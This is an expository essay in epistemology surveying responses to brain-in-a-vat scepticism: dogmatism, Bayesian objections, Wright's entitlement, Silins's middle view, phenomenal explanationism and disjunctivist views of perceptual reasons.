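Weatherson rejects the sceptic's conclusion. He argues that to avoid it we must either say that people can know a priori some things that could have turned out false, such as the conditional, or deny that people should always update by conditionalisation. He prefers the second option. He compares conditionalisation with the rule that, after learning E, you should believe H only if you already believed "if E, then H". Someone who followed that rule would have to decide before any inquiry what every possible piece of evidence would support, and could afterwards only collect evidence and apply those decisions. Weatherson finds this very implausible, because sometimes we can see what evidence supports only once we have it.

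This fits dogmatism well. Perhaps nobody can work out what a visual experience would make it reasonable to believe until they have had one. This would also explain why conditionalisation gives the right answer for Jack, who knows what it is like to see hands and what the three cards would lead to. But to complete the reply, a dogmatist needs to replace conditionalisation with a rule on which an experience as of hands raises the probability that you are not a BIV. Moretti reports that in 2007 Weatherson proposed using imprecise probabilities and a non-standard updating rule for this purpose. Imprecision alone would not be enough, because even if your credence in not-BIV is a range, say from 0.5 to 0.99, conditionalising on e lowers every number in it.

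The other option helps Pryor much less. If you know a priori that you are not a BIV, you can answer the sceptic without relying on your experience. You could then accept the sceptic's demand for antecedent justification and claim to meet it, as conservatives do.

### Doubts about logic

Dogmatists might instead question the logic behind the derivation. In classical logic, either a proposition or its negation is true, so your credences in BIV and not-BIV must add up to 1, and one can go up only if the other goes down. Intuitionistic logic does not include this law of excluded middle. In a theory of probability based on intuitionistic logic, your credences in BIV and not-BIV may add up to less than 1.

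Smith, in *Intuitionistic Probability and the Bayesian Objection to Dogmatism*, gives a simple example. Suppose you assign a third of your credence to BIV and a third to not-BIV, and leave a third unassigned. When you have the experience, you divide the unassigned third equally between the two, and each rises to a half. So the experience can make it more probable that you are not a BIV. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, prove that you can get such a result without accepting intuitionistic logic. If you are at all unsure whether classical or intuitionistic logic is correct, your credences may obey the weaker intuitionistic laws, and the experience can then raise the probability of the conditional that Weatherson discusses. They think it would be wildly implausible to require everyone to be certain of classical logic.

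Smith replies that general doubts about logic are not enough. Someone who takes intuitionism seriously may doubt that "Either I'm wearing socks or I'm not" is true just because of its form, but she has no reason to doubt that it is *true*. To escape White's result, a dogmatist must be less than fully confident in the particular claim that either she is a BIV with this experience or she isn't. As Smith puts it, she has to suspect that there is no fact of the matter. That suspicion is very hard to justify, because a brain is either in a vat or not, even if its owner could never find out. Relying on it would also be a strange way to defend common sense, since ordinary people who trust their eyes have no such suspicion.

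### No reason and low credence

In the worked example, your credence in being a BIV was 0.01 before you had any experience as of hands. We can ask where that number came from. Jack can get his odds from the cards, and you can get the odds for the woman in the coat from a survey. Nobody has comparable information about vats, and we can't get it by looking when we are debating the sceptic.

In a 2010 paper that Moretti discusses, Peter Kung distinguishes having *no reason* to believe a hypothesis from having a low credence in it. You have no reason in this sense if nothing available to you counts for or against the hypothesis. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about a coin may both give heads a credence of 0.5, but only the first has evidence that supports that number. If you have no reason to believe or reject the BIV hypothesis, a credence function still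 assigns it a number, but that number doesn't measure how much justification you have. Kung therefore revises the Bayesian account of support so that evidence can support a proposition even if conditionalising on the evidence doesn't raise its probability.

This denies a principle that Smith calls Just, on which learning something cannot give you justification for P if it makes P less probable. There are independent reasons to doubt the principle. Some philosophers think that the odds alone, however long, do not justify you in believing that your lottery ticket has lost, but that a newspaper report of the result does, even though newspapers sometimes make mistakes. Smith has defended a similar view, on which slightly weaker evidence can sometimes justify a belief that stronger statistical evidence could not. A dogmatist might say that the fall from 0.99 to 0.984 is similar, because you have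 an experience to justify your belief only after the fall. But Smith doubts that the sceptical case has the right structure for this reply, and suspects that dogmatists would do better not to challenge the principle.

He also gives an example that makes the conclusion hard to accept even without numbers. Suppose you have a paranoid worry that you are a brain in a vat, fed the appearance of a mole on your left thigh. You roll up your trousers and there seems to be a mole. You will hardly be relieved, since this is what you were afraid of. A dogmatist can say that your worry stops you from relying on what you see, as it did for people who doubted Moore's premise. But the discovery would be no more reassuring to a calm friend who had no view about the hypothesis and wondered whether it was true.

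Moretti thinks whether dogmatism can answer the sceptic depends on whether we can assign a starting credence to the BIV hypothesis. If we can, then anyone who notices her experience can work out what it supports, and the result will overrule whatever immediate justification she had. Her answer to the sceptic would then depend on her starting credences. Some Bayesians would give BIV and not-BIV a credence of 0.5 each when there is no evidence either way, and by White's limit she could then never be more than 0.5 confident that she has hands. Others would let her choose any coherent starting credence. The dogmatist can object that neither policy is based on evidence, so neither settles what the person is justified in believing. If there is no proper starting credence, nothing overrules the justification her experience gives her.

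Moretti doubts this defence because good explanations may deserve higher starting credences than bad ones. If the everyday view of the world explains our experience better than the BIV hypothesis, we may have a reason, independent of perception, to give the BIV hypothesis a low credence. That would help us answer the sceptic, but dogmatism would contribute little to the answer. If there is no such reason, dogmatists who accept closure still have to explain how anyone is justified in rejecting the BIV hypothesis. They would have to follow Kung and say that seeing your hands justifies you in rejecting it without making it any less likely that you are a BIV.

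## Other grounds for rejecting the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis

If White's probability argument is correct, seeing your hands can make you confident that you have them only if you could already reasonably be confident that you are not a BIV. The experience can't justify that earlier confidence, so something else must. Philosophers disagree about what that is and whether it is part of what justifies your belief that you have hands. Some think the argument misdescribes our evidence, and that experience can therefore justify the belief on its own.

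### A default justification

White himself sketches a fallback position, on which everyone has a default justification for trusting appearances. This justification does not come from experience, and nobody has to earn it. Even a child who has never heard of vats can have it, because it does not require having considered how one might be deceived.

The default supplies the prior justification that the probability argument requires. In the worked example, you were 0.99 confident that you were not a BIV before you looked, and 0.984 confident that you had hands afterwards. White can say that the 0.99 was reasonable from the start. Pryor answers the sceptic differently, by denying SPJ while granting that any justification for rejecting the demon hypothesis rests partly on perception. Someone who relies on the default can accept SPJ and deny that such justification must rest even partly on perception.

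But it is unclear why anyone should have this justification. Silins describes the idea of a default entitlement, on which you have reason to reject a sceptical hypothesis whenever you have no reason to suspect that it is true. He points out that this specifies when people have the justification without explaining why they have it. He also doubts that the denial of a sceptical hypothesis is a better candidate for immediate justification than the proposition that there is a hand. If we may accept one of them without support, a dogmatist will ask why it shouldn't be the proposition about the hand.

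White can answer that a default justification for believing that you have hands would not be enough, because by his argument experience lowers the probability that you are not a BIV. That is a good reason to think that we *need* a default justification for rejecting the BIV hypothesis, but not that we have one. A sceptic can use the same argument to conclude that perception justifies nothing.

### Wright's Humean argument

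Wright has said much more about how people could have such a starting point. In his contribution to *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies 2004), he distinguishes two kinds of sceptical argument. Cartesian arguments describe a scenario, such as a lifelong dream or a vat. Humean arguments, which he models on Hume's doubts about induction, describe no scenario and instead accuse our ordinary procedures of going round in a circle. The Humean argument about perception concerns three propositions:

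- (I) My current experience is in all respects as if I have two hands.
- (II) I have two hands.
- (III) There is a material world.

It has four premises, slightly simplified here, and a conclusion:

1. Propositions like II can be justified only by evidence like I.
2. I is evidence for II only if you already have warrant for III.
3. So you can't get your warrant for III by inferring it from II.
4. You can't get warrant for III in any other way.
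5. So you have no warrant for II.

The same pattern of argument applies to other minds and the past. Someone behaves as if she is in pain, so she is in pain, so there are minds besides mine. I seem to remember rain yesterday, so it rained yesterday, so the world did not begin today with all its apparent traces of a past.

A dogmatist rejects step 2 for perception. Wright allows that this might work in particular cases but sees no hope that it could work everywhere. He argues that at any moment we are directly aware of only a small part of what we can think about, and we need evidence for the rest. Whenever we use evidence of one kind to draw conclusions about facts of another kind, we seem to take for granted that facts of the second kind exist and that the evidence broadly reflects them. This is a fair challenge to extending dogmatism to every subject, but Pryor defends dogmatism only for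 perception.

Wright himself replies to step 4. The circle shows that you can't get *evidence* that there is a material world. A Cartesian argument shows at most that you can't get evidence that you are not dreaming or in a vat. Neither result implies that you have no warrant, unless all warrant consists in having evidence. Wright proposes that some warrant, which he calls *entitlement*, does not. If you are entitled to accept a proposition, it is rational for you to accept it even though nobody has found out anything that supports it.

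### What we may trust without evidence

Since it sounds wrong to say that anyone may *believe* something without evidence, Wright makes entitlement a warrant for *trust*, an attitude that excludes doubt but doesn't require evidence. Merely acting on an assumption would not be enough. A cautious motorist may drive as if every other motorist were a dangerous fool without believing it. But you can't rationally come to believe that it is snowing, on the basis of what you see and hear, while you keep an open mind about whether your senses are working.

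He then looks for grounds on which such trust could be rational. In one example, Robinson Crusoe is starving on an island where the only food is strange, luridly coloured fruit. He has no reason to think that the fruit is edible, but he should eat it, because it may save him and can't leave him worse off than starvation would. Similarly, if our senses can reveal the world, observation is the best way to learn about it, and if they can't, no other method will do better. So we are entitled to rely on observation, and Wright calls this entitlement *strategic*.

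His second kind, *entitlement of cognitive project*, comes from what every inquiry takes for granted. If you count the books on a shelf and get 26, you have presupposed that your eyes and memory were working and that no books appeared or vanished while you counted. You could check some of this, but the check would have presuppositions of its own. Wright proposes that you are entitled to a presupposition when you have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that were no more secure, and so on without end.

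This doesn't license trust in just anything. Someone who predicts the winners at Newmarket by rolling dice presupposes that the dice are a good guide, but could easily test them against the race results. That test relies on methods more secure than the dice, so the second condition fails.

The proposal covers the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis. Whenever you use your senses to find something out, you presuppose that you are not in a vat, and any test of this would presuppose it too. A strategic entitlement would not be enough, because the world could be generally open to your senses even if somebody had put your brain in a vat yesterday.

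Neither entitlement covers proposition III, however. The strategic argument already assumes that there are material things among which we have to find our way. III also fails the second condition on cognitive projects, which is that each check would call for another, because we have no idea how to check III at all. Wright has a third kind of entitlement, based on what we must presuppose in order to decide rationally what to do, but he uses it to defend induction and sees no obvious way to extend it to matter. He can only suggest a fourth, an *entitlement of substance*. Perhaps nobody can think of experience as revealing an independent world without some idea of what that world contains, and perhaps we are therefore entitled to our idea of it. He admits that this is the barest outline, and asks what would stop people from claiming an entitlement to wood spirits or ectoplasm in the same way.

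Entitlement gives Wright a worked-out reply to the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis but only a sketch of a reply to the Humean argument, even though that argument was a large part of his reason for thinking that experience can't justify beliefs without further support.

### Does trust make anything more likely?

Crusoe's hunger is a good reason to eat the fruit, but it has no bearing on whether the fruit is poisonous. The same objection applies to entitlement in general. In *Entitlement, value and rationality*, Pedersen (2009) asks whether entitlement of cognitive project is an *epistemic* warrant, since no epistemic reasons seem to support it. One reply he considers is that trusting such a presupposition is a dominant strategy: it sometimes does better than the alternatives and never does worse. But a free lottery ticket is worth taking even if it will almost certainly lose. Similarly, having nothing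 to lose by trusting our senses does not make them likely to be trustworthy.

This creates a difficulty with White's inequality, which limits how confident an experience can make you. Wright is prepared to concede that we may have no reason to think propositions like III more likely to be true than not. If the same goes for "I am not a BIV", it is hard to see how your credence in it before the experience could reasonably be above a half, and the experience could not raise your credence in having hands above a half either. Wright could reply that trust excludes doubt, so anyone entitled to trust is also entitled to a high credence. He would then need to explain how a warrant that has nothing to do with truth can determine how likely something is.

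Wright considers a related version of the leaching problem. If we take a risk in accepting without evidence that there is a material world, we seem to take the same risk in accepting that there is a hand here, and so we seem not to know that there is, since knowledge is supposed to be safe. He answers that the risk attaches to the further belief that our evidence is reliable, not to our belief about the hand, for which we may in fact have reliable evidence. On this strategy, which Wright openly calls damage limitation, we may know that we have hands and be entitled to claim that we know it, but we have to give up the claim to know that we know it.

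Wright's account of entitlement has drawn two objections. *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* argues that the leaching problem remains, since it is still hard to see how secure knowledge could rest on something less secure. *On Epistemic Alchemy* objects that Wright makes it too easy to turn an entitlement merely to accept a proposition into a justification for believing it. One example of this is McBride's argument that Wright gains evidence for a material world from Moore's proof.

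Wright also concedes in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (Wright 2014) that the most powerful consideration in favour of dogmatism is that we don't want to deny that children have warranted beliefs about what they see, even though they have never considered trick lighting or disguised mules. He thinks conservatives have a stronger case when somebody *claims* to have warrant, like the man in his imagined conversation who says he needs no view on whether it is reasonable to trust one's eyes.

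SPJ is a condition on *having* justification. So if you need an entitlement only to claim justification, a dogmatist can accept everything Wright says about entitlement and still answer the sceptic by rejecting SPJ.

### Silins's middle view

Silins raises another problem for conservatives, whatever they think the independent justification is. A belief has doxastic justification only if you base it on what justifies it. If part of what justifies your belief about your hands is an independent justification for rejecting sceptical hypotheses, you ought to base the belief partly on that, but it is hard to see that anyone does. *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?* compares this with the objection to coherentism that people do not typically base their beliefs on how well they fit together.

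A conservative could borrow Wright's comparison with logic. We accept that people can reason well by simple valid rules that they have never justified and wouldn't know how to justify. Perhaps the entitlement to trust one's senses works like permission to use a rule, rather than like a premise on which one's belief must be based. But the less the entitlement figures in a person's reasoning, the harder it is to distinguish conservatism from the view that experience alone justifies belief under certain conditions.

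Silins also asks how we would explain why Moore has any reason to believe that he has hands. A natural answer is that it looks to him as if he has hands. A conservative can accept this answer but ought to add that Moore also has good grounds for ruling out a deceiving demon, and to Silins this addition seems beside the point. This is weak evidence against conservatism, because everyday explanations leave a lot out. If someone asks why a match lit, we say that somebody struck it and don't mention the oxygen.

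Silins agrees with dogmatists that experience gives you immediate justification for believing that you have hands. But he also accepts the probabilistic reasoning that the experience makes it less likely that you are not a BIV, so he denies that it gives you justification for believing that you are not one. Since he accepts closure, he concludes that anyone with justification for believing that she has hands must also have justification, independent of the experience, for rejecting the BIV hypothesis. It does not follow that this independent justification is part of what justifies her belief about her hands. Silins compares this with colour. Even if all red things are disposed to look red, that disposition may not be what makes them red.

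It would still be an odd coincidence if people who had one of these justifications always had the other. Silins offers an explanation:

1. If your experience justifies you in believing that you have hands, you have no reason to suspect that you are a BIV.
2. If you have no reason to suspect that you are a BIV, you have reason to reject the hypothesis.
3. So if your experience justifies you in believing that you have hands, you have reason to reject the BIV hypothesis.

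The first step is common ground, since a reason to suspect that you are a BIV would be a defeater. The second is the default entitlement. On this account, the absence of grounds for suspicion may help to explain both justifications, much as a fall in air pressure explains both a barometer reading and a storm, though neither causes the other.

In *Silins's Liberalism* (2012), Kotzen argues that this explanation fails. If so, Silins cannot explain why perceptual justification *requires* justification for rejecting sceptical hypotheses. Kotzen thinks we should then prefer either White and Wright's view or Pryor's to Silins's intermediate one. White and Wright can explain the requirement because they hold that the independent justification helps to produce the perceptual justification. Pryor denies the requirement, so he does not have to explain it.

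A thought experiment shows why Silins's position is uncomfortable. Suppose someone has an experience as of hands and no reason for suspicion, but lacks the default entitlement. If independent justification is necessary, her experience doesn't justify her in believing that she has hands. Yet the experience is supposed to justify by itself, and nothing defeats it. The obvious explanation is that she is missing something that contributes to perceptual justification, which is what conservatives think. Silins can reply that such a person is impossible, by the second step of his argument, and that we learn little from asking what would be true of her. That reply is reasonable, but it makes his view depend entirely on a default entitlement that nobody has yet explained.

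Silins doesn't try to explain where our independent justification for rejecting the hypothesis comes from. He mentions Cohen's suggestion that it is rational to reject sceptical hypotheses without evidence, Vogel's appeal to the best explanation of our experience, and Wright's notion of entitlement, and claims only that at least one such account is correct. He also admits that his kind of view is of little use against a sceptic. It answers the claim that perceptual justification *rests on* independent justification that we don't have, but not the weaker claim that we need the independent justification and lack it.

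### The best explanation of how things look

Explanationists argue that we should reject the BIV hypothesis because it explains our experience less well than the everyday view does. McCain and Moretti's version, in *Explaining Phenomenal Explanationism*, combines a phenomenal conception of evidence, on which your evidence consists ultimately of how things appear to you, with an explanationist account of what that evidence supports.

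The best explanation need not be the true one. In one of McCain and Moretti's examples, a villain frames an innocent person for a crime. If the frame-up is good, that person's guilt best explains the evidence, so investigators are justified in believing something false. Similarly, a computer causes a BIV's experience as of hands, but hands would explain the experience better, so the BIV has justification for believing that it has hands and none for believing that it is a BIV. The theory therefore agrees with dogmatists about the duplicate in the vat.

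Littlejohn (2014), in *Skeptical Thoughts Concerning Explanationism and Skepticism*, asks what explanationists want to explain and how we have access to it. If the data include facts about tables, the sceptic will not grant them. If they are only facts about our experience, it seems we must first establish what our experience is like. McCain and Moretti reject this requirement. On their theory, you must have the evidence, but you don't have to justify a belief that you have it, because you are not drawing an inference.

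The more pressing question is whether the BIV hypothesis is the worse explanation. A crude version, on which a computer causes your experiences and nothing more is specified, is clearly worse, because it doesn't explain why you have these experiences and not others. But a sceptic can add that the computer has a part corresponding to each thing you seem to see, and that these parts affect one another, and you, just as the real things would. McCain argues in his 2025 book, *Explanatory Solutions to Skeptical Problems*, that sceptical hypotheses still have theoretical commitments that the everyday view avoids. He might think so because the everyday view explains your experience of a hand by a hand, whereas the sceptic needs a computer, a program, and something in the program that stands in for the hand.

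In *A Critique of Phenomenal Explanationism*, Hasan (2026) questions whether sceptical hypotheses have these asymmetric commitments. A sceptic could argue that the everyday view commits us to more, since it includes billions of galaxies that nobody will ever visit, while the computer has to produce only what one person experiences. It isn't obvious how to weigh a large universe against a small one with an extra layer of machinery.

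Hasan's *Skepticism and Spatial Objects* defends the general explanationist strategy by appealing to spatial properties and how things project into a point of view. A coin looks round from the front and elliptical from the side, and the look changes smoothly as you walk round it. A single round object in space explains the whole series. A computer can produce the same series, but only because its program reproduces the geometry. *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?* also argues that attending to the explanatory features of sceptical hypotheses, including dreams, should raise our opinion of explanationist replies.

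The theory would have a problem if the two explanations were equally good. Steup raises the general problem of ties in *Problems for phenomenal explanationism* (2024). In his example, the light in his study goes out, and a blown fuse would explain this as well as a burnt-out bulb. But he remembers that the fuse has never blown and that the bulb is several years old, so he has more reason to think the bulb burnt out. McCain and Moretti reply that these memories are part of his total evidence, which as a whole favours the bulb explanation. They are probably right about the light, but their reply does not work for the BIV hypothesis. That hypothesis is meant to explain all of your experiences and apparent memories at once, so you have no further evidence to break a tie.

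A sceptic might also propose a vaguer hypothesis. McCain and Moretti discuss Richard Fumerton's suggestion that our experiences have some cause or other, and point out that the everyday view implies this, so the two aren't rivals. The suggestion becomes a rival if we add "other than the things we seem to perceive". That hypothesis explains almost nothing, but a claim can be likely without explaining much, since a less specific claim can be true in more ways. An explanationist who wants to satisfy White's inequality therefore has to show that bad explanations deserve low credences, not just that they are bad.

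McAllister's remaining complaint is that ordinary believers may have explanatory grounds without basing their beliefs on them. McCain and Moretti answer that people need only *appreciate* their evidence. By this they mean that it must appear to a reflective person that the evidence supports her belief, while an unreflective person need only be disposed to have such an appearance. In his 2026 paper, McAllister denies that most people are disposed to recognise explanatory considerations, much less to give them a prominent role in forming unreflective beliefs.

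The two sides may be talking about different dispositions. A ten-year-old who is asked whether the look of a dog supports the belief that there is a dog will say yes, though she may never think about explanations. McCain and Moretti apparently require only that. But if so, her belief shows no sensitivity to explanation, and a dogmatist would predict the same answer. Hasan separately argues that the requirement to appreciate one's evidence has counterintuitive results.

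This is the same difficulty that Silins finds in conservatism, and it has the same limits. It suggests that people do not base their beliefs on explanatory grounds, but they may still have those grounds. Having them would be enough to answer Pryor's sceptic, who denies even propositional justification.

### Seeing as a reason that guarantees truth

All these proposals assume that you and a BIV with the same experiences have the same perceptual reasons. Pryor assumes it too when he concedes at the outset that perceptual justification is always defeasible and that all our experiences could be false. Schönbaumsfeld, in *The 'Default View' of Perceptual Reasons and 'Closure-Based' Sceptical Arguments*, calls this assumption the Reasons Identity Thesis and argues that it, not closure, gives the sceptic an opening.

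Schönbaumsfeld takes an example from Dretske in which Jimmy looks into a jar and sees cookies. If he were in a vat, he might be unable to tell the difference, and we tend to infer that his reason for believing there are cookies is no better than it would be there. She objects that this does not follow. In the vat his experience would not be of cookies, yet nobody infers from his inability to tell the two apart that his actual experience isn't of cookies either. Similarly, seeing cookies may give Jimmy a reason that he could not have if there were none, and that he would only *seem* to have in the vat.

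On this view, White's argument uses the wrong evidence. Your evidence is that you *see* your hands, which rules out your being a BIV. It is not that you have an experience as of hands, which a BIV would also have. Epistemological disjunctivism, as Echeverri defines it, adds that in the best cases you know what you see because you have a reason that guarantees truth and that you can also recognise by reflecting.

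The drawback is that your duplicate in the vat does not have your justification. Silins objects that views of this kind give us too little justification when we are deceived and too much when we are not. Such views also don't help you tell whether you are seeing your hands or only seem to be, since everything will appear the same in either case. Schönbaumsfeld leaves open whether we can know that we are in the good case, and says that the aim is to show where the problem lies, not to refute scepticism. Echeverri uses the principles behind disjunctivism to build a new sceptical argument about how a person's situation changes over time. Duncan Pritchard, in an *Open-access Book Symposium* on his *Epistemic Angst*, argues that scepticism based on closure has a different source, and requires a different solution, from scepticism based on the idea that our evidence favours neither hypothesis.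 If he is right, better perceptual reasons might answer only the second.

### What has to come first

The views differ on what is needed before an experience can justify you in believing that you have hands, and on what justifies you in rejecting the BIV hypothesis.

| View | What you need in order to be justified about hands | What justifies rejecting the BIV hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Dogmatism (Pryor's version) | An experience as of hands and no defeaters | The experience, by way of the belief about hands |
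| Default justification | The experience, plus a default justification for trusting appearances | The default justification |
| Entitlement | The experience, plus entitlement to trust your senses and to accept a material world | The entitlement, without evidence |
| Silins's middle view | The experience and no defeaters, always accompanied by justification for rejecting BIV | Something independent of the experience |
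| Phenomenal explanationism | An appearance that its own truth best explains, given all your evidence | The BIV hypothesis is the worse explanation |
| Truth-guaranteeing reasons | Actually seeing your hands | Seeing your hands |

Only the default and entitlement views make your justification for rejecting the BIV hypothesis part of what supports your belief about your hands. On these views, SPJ is true and we meet its requirement. Explanationism and the view about truth-guaranteeing reasons require instead that hands really be the best explanation, or that you really be seeing them, but you don't first need justification for believing that the condition holds. A sceptic can still question whether it holds, but not by appealing to SPJ.

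Steup argues that phenomenal explanationism does not allow immediate justification, which would separate it sharply from dogmatism. The view does make justification depend on more than the experience and the absence of defeaters. But Pryor defines immediate justification as justification that does not rest on your justification for any other proposition. If McCain and Moretti are right that you need no justified belief about what explains what, phenomenal explanationism may still allow justification of that kind.

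Explanation could also give Silins what he lacks. If having hands explains your experience better than being a brain in a vat does, that might justify you both in believing that you have hands and in rejecting the BIV hypothesis, without either justification resting on the other. So a dogmatist who cannot believe that an experience could justify rejecting a hypothesis it makes more likely can say that explanation justifies the rejection, and still hold that the belief about hands rests on the experience alone. The reply to the sceptic would then need two parts, and the second, the case against the BIV hypothesis, would depend on whether McCain or Hasan is right about that hypothesis's drawbacks.
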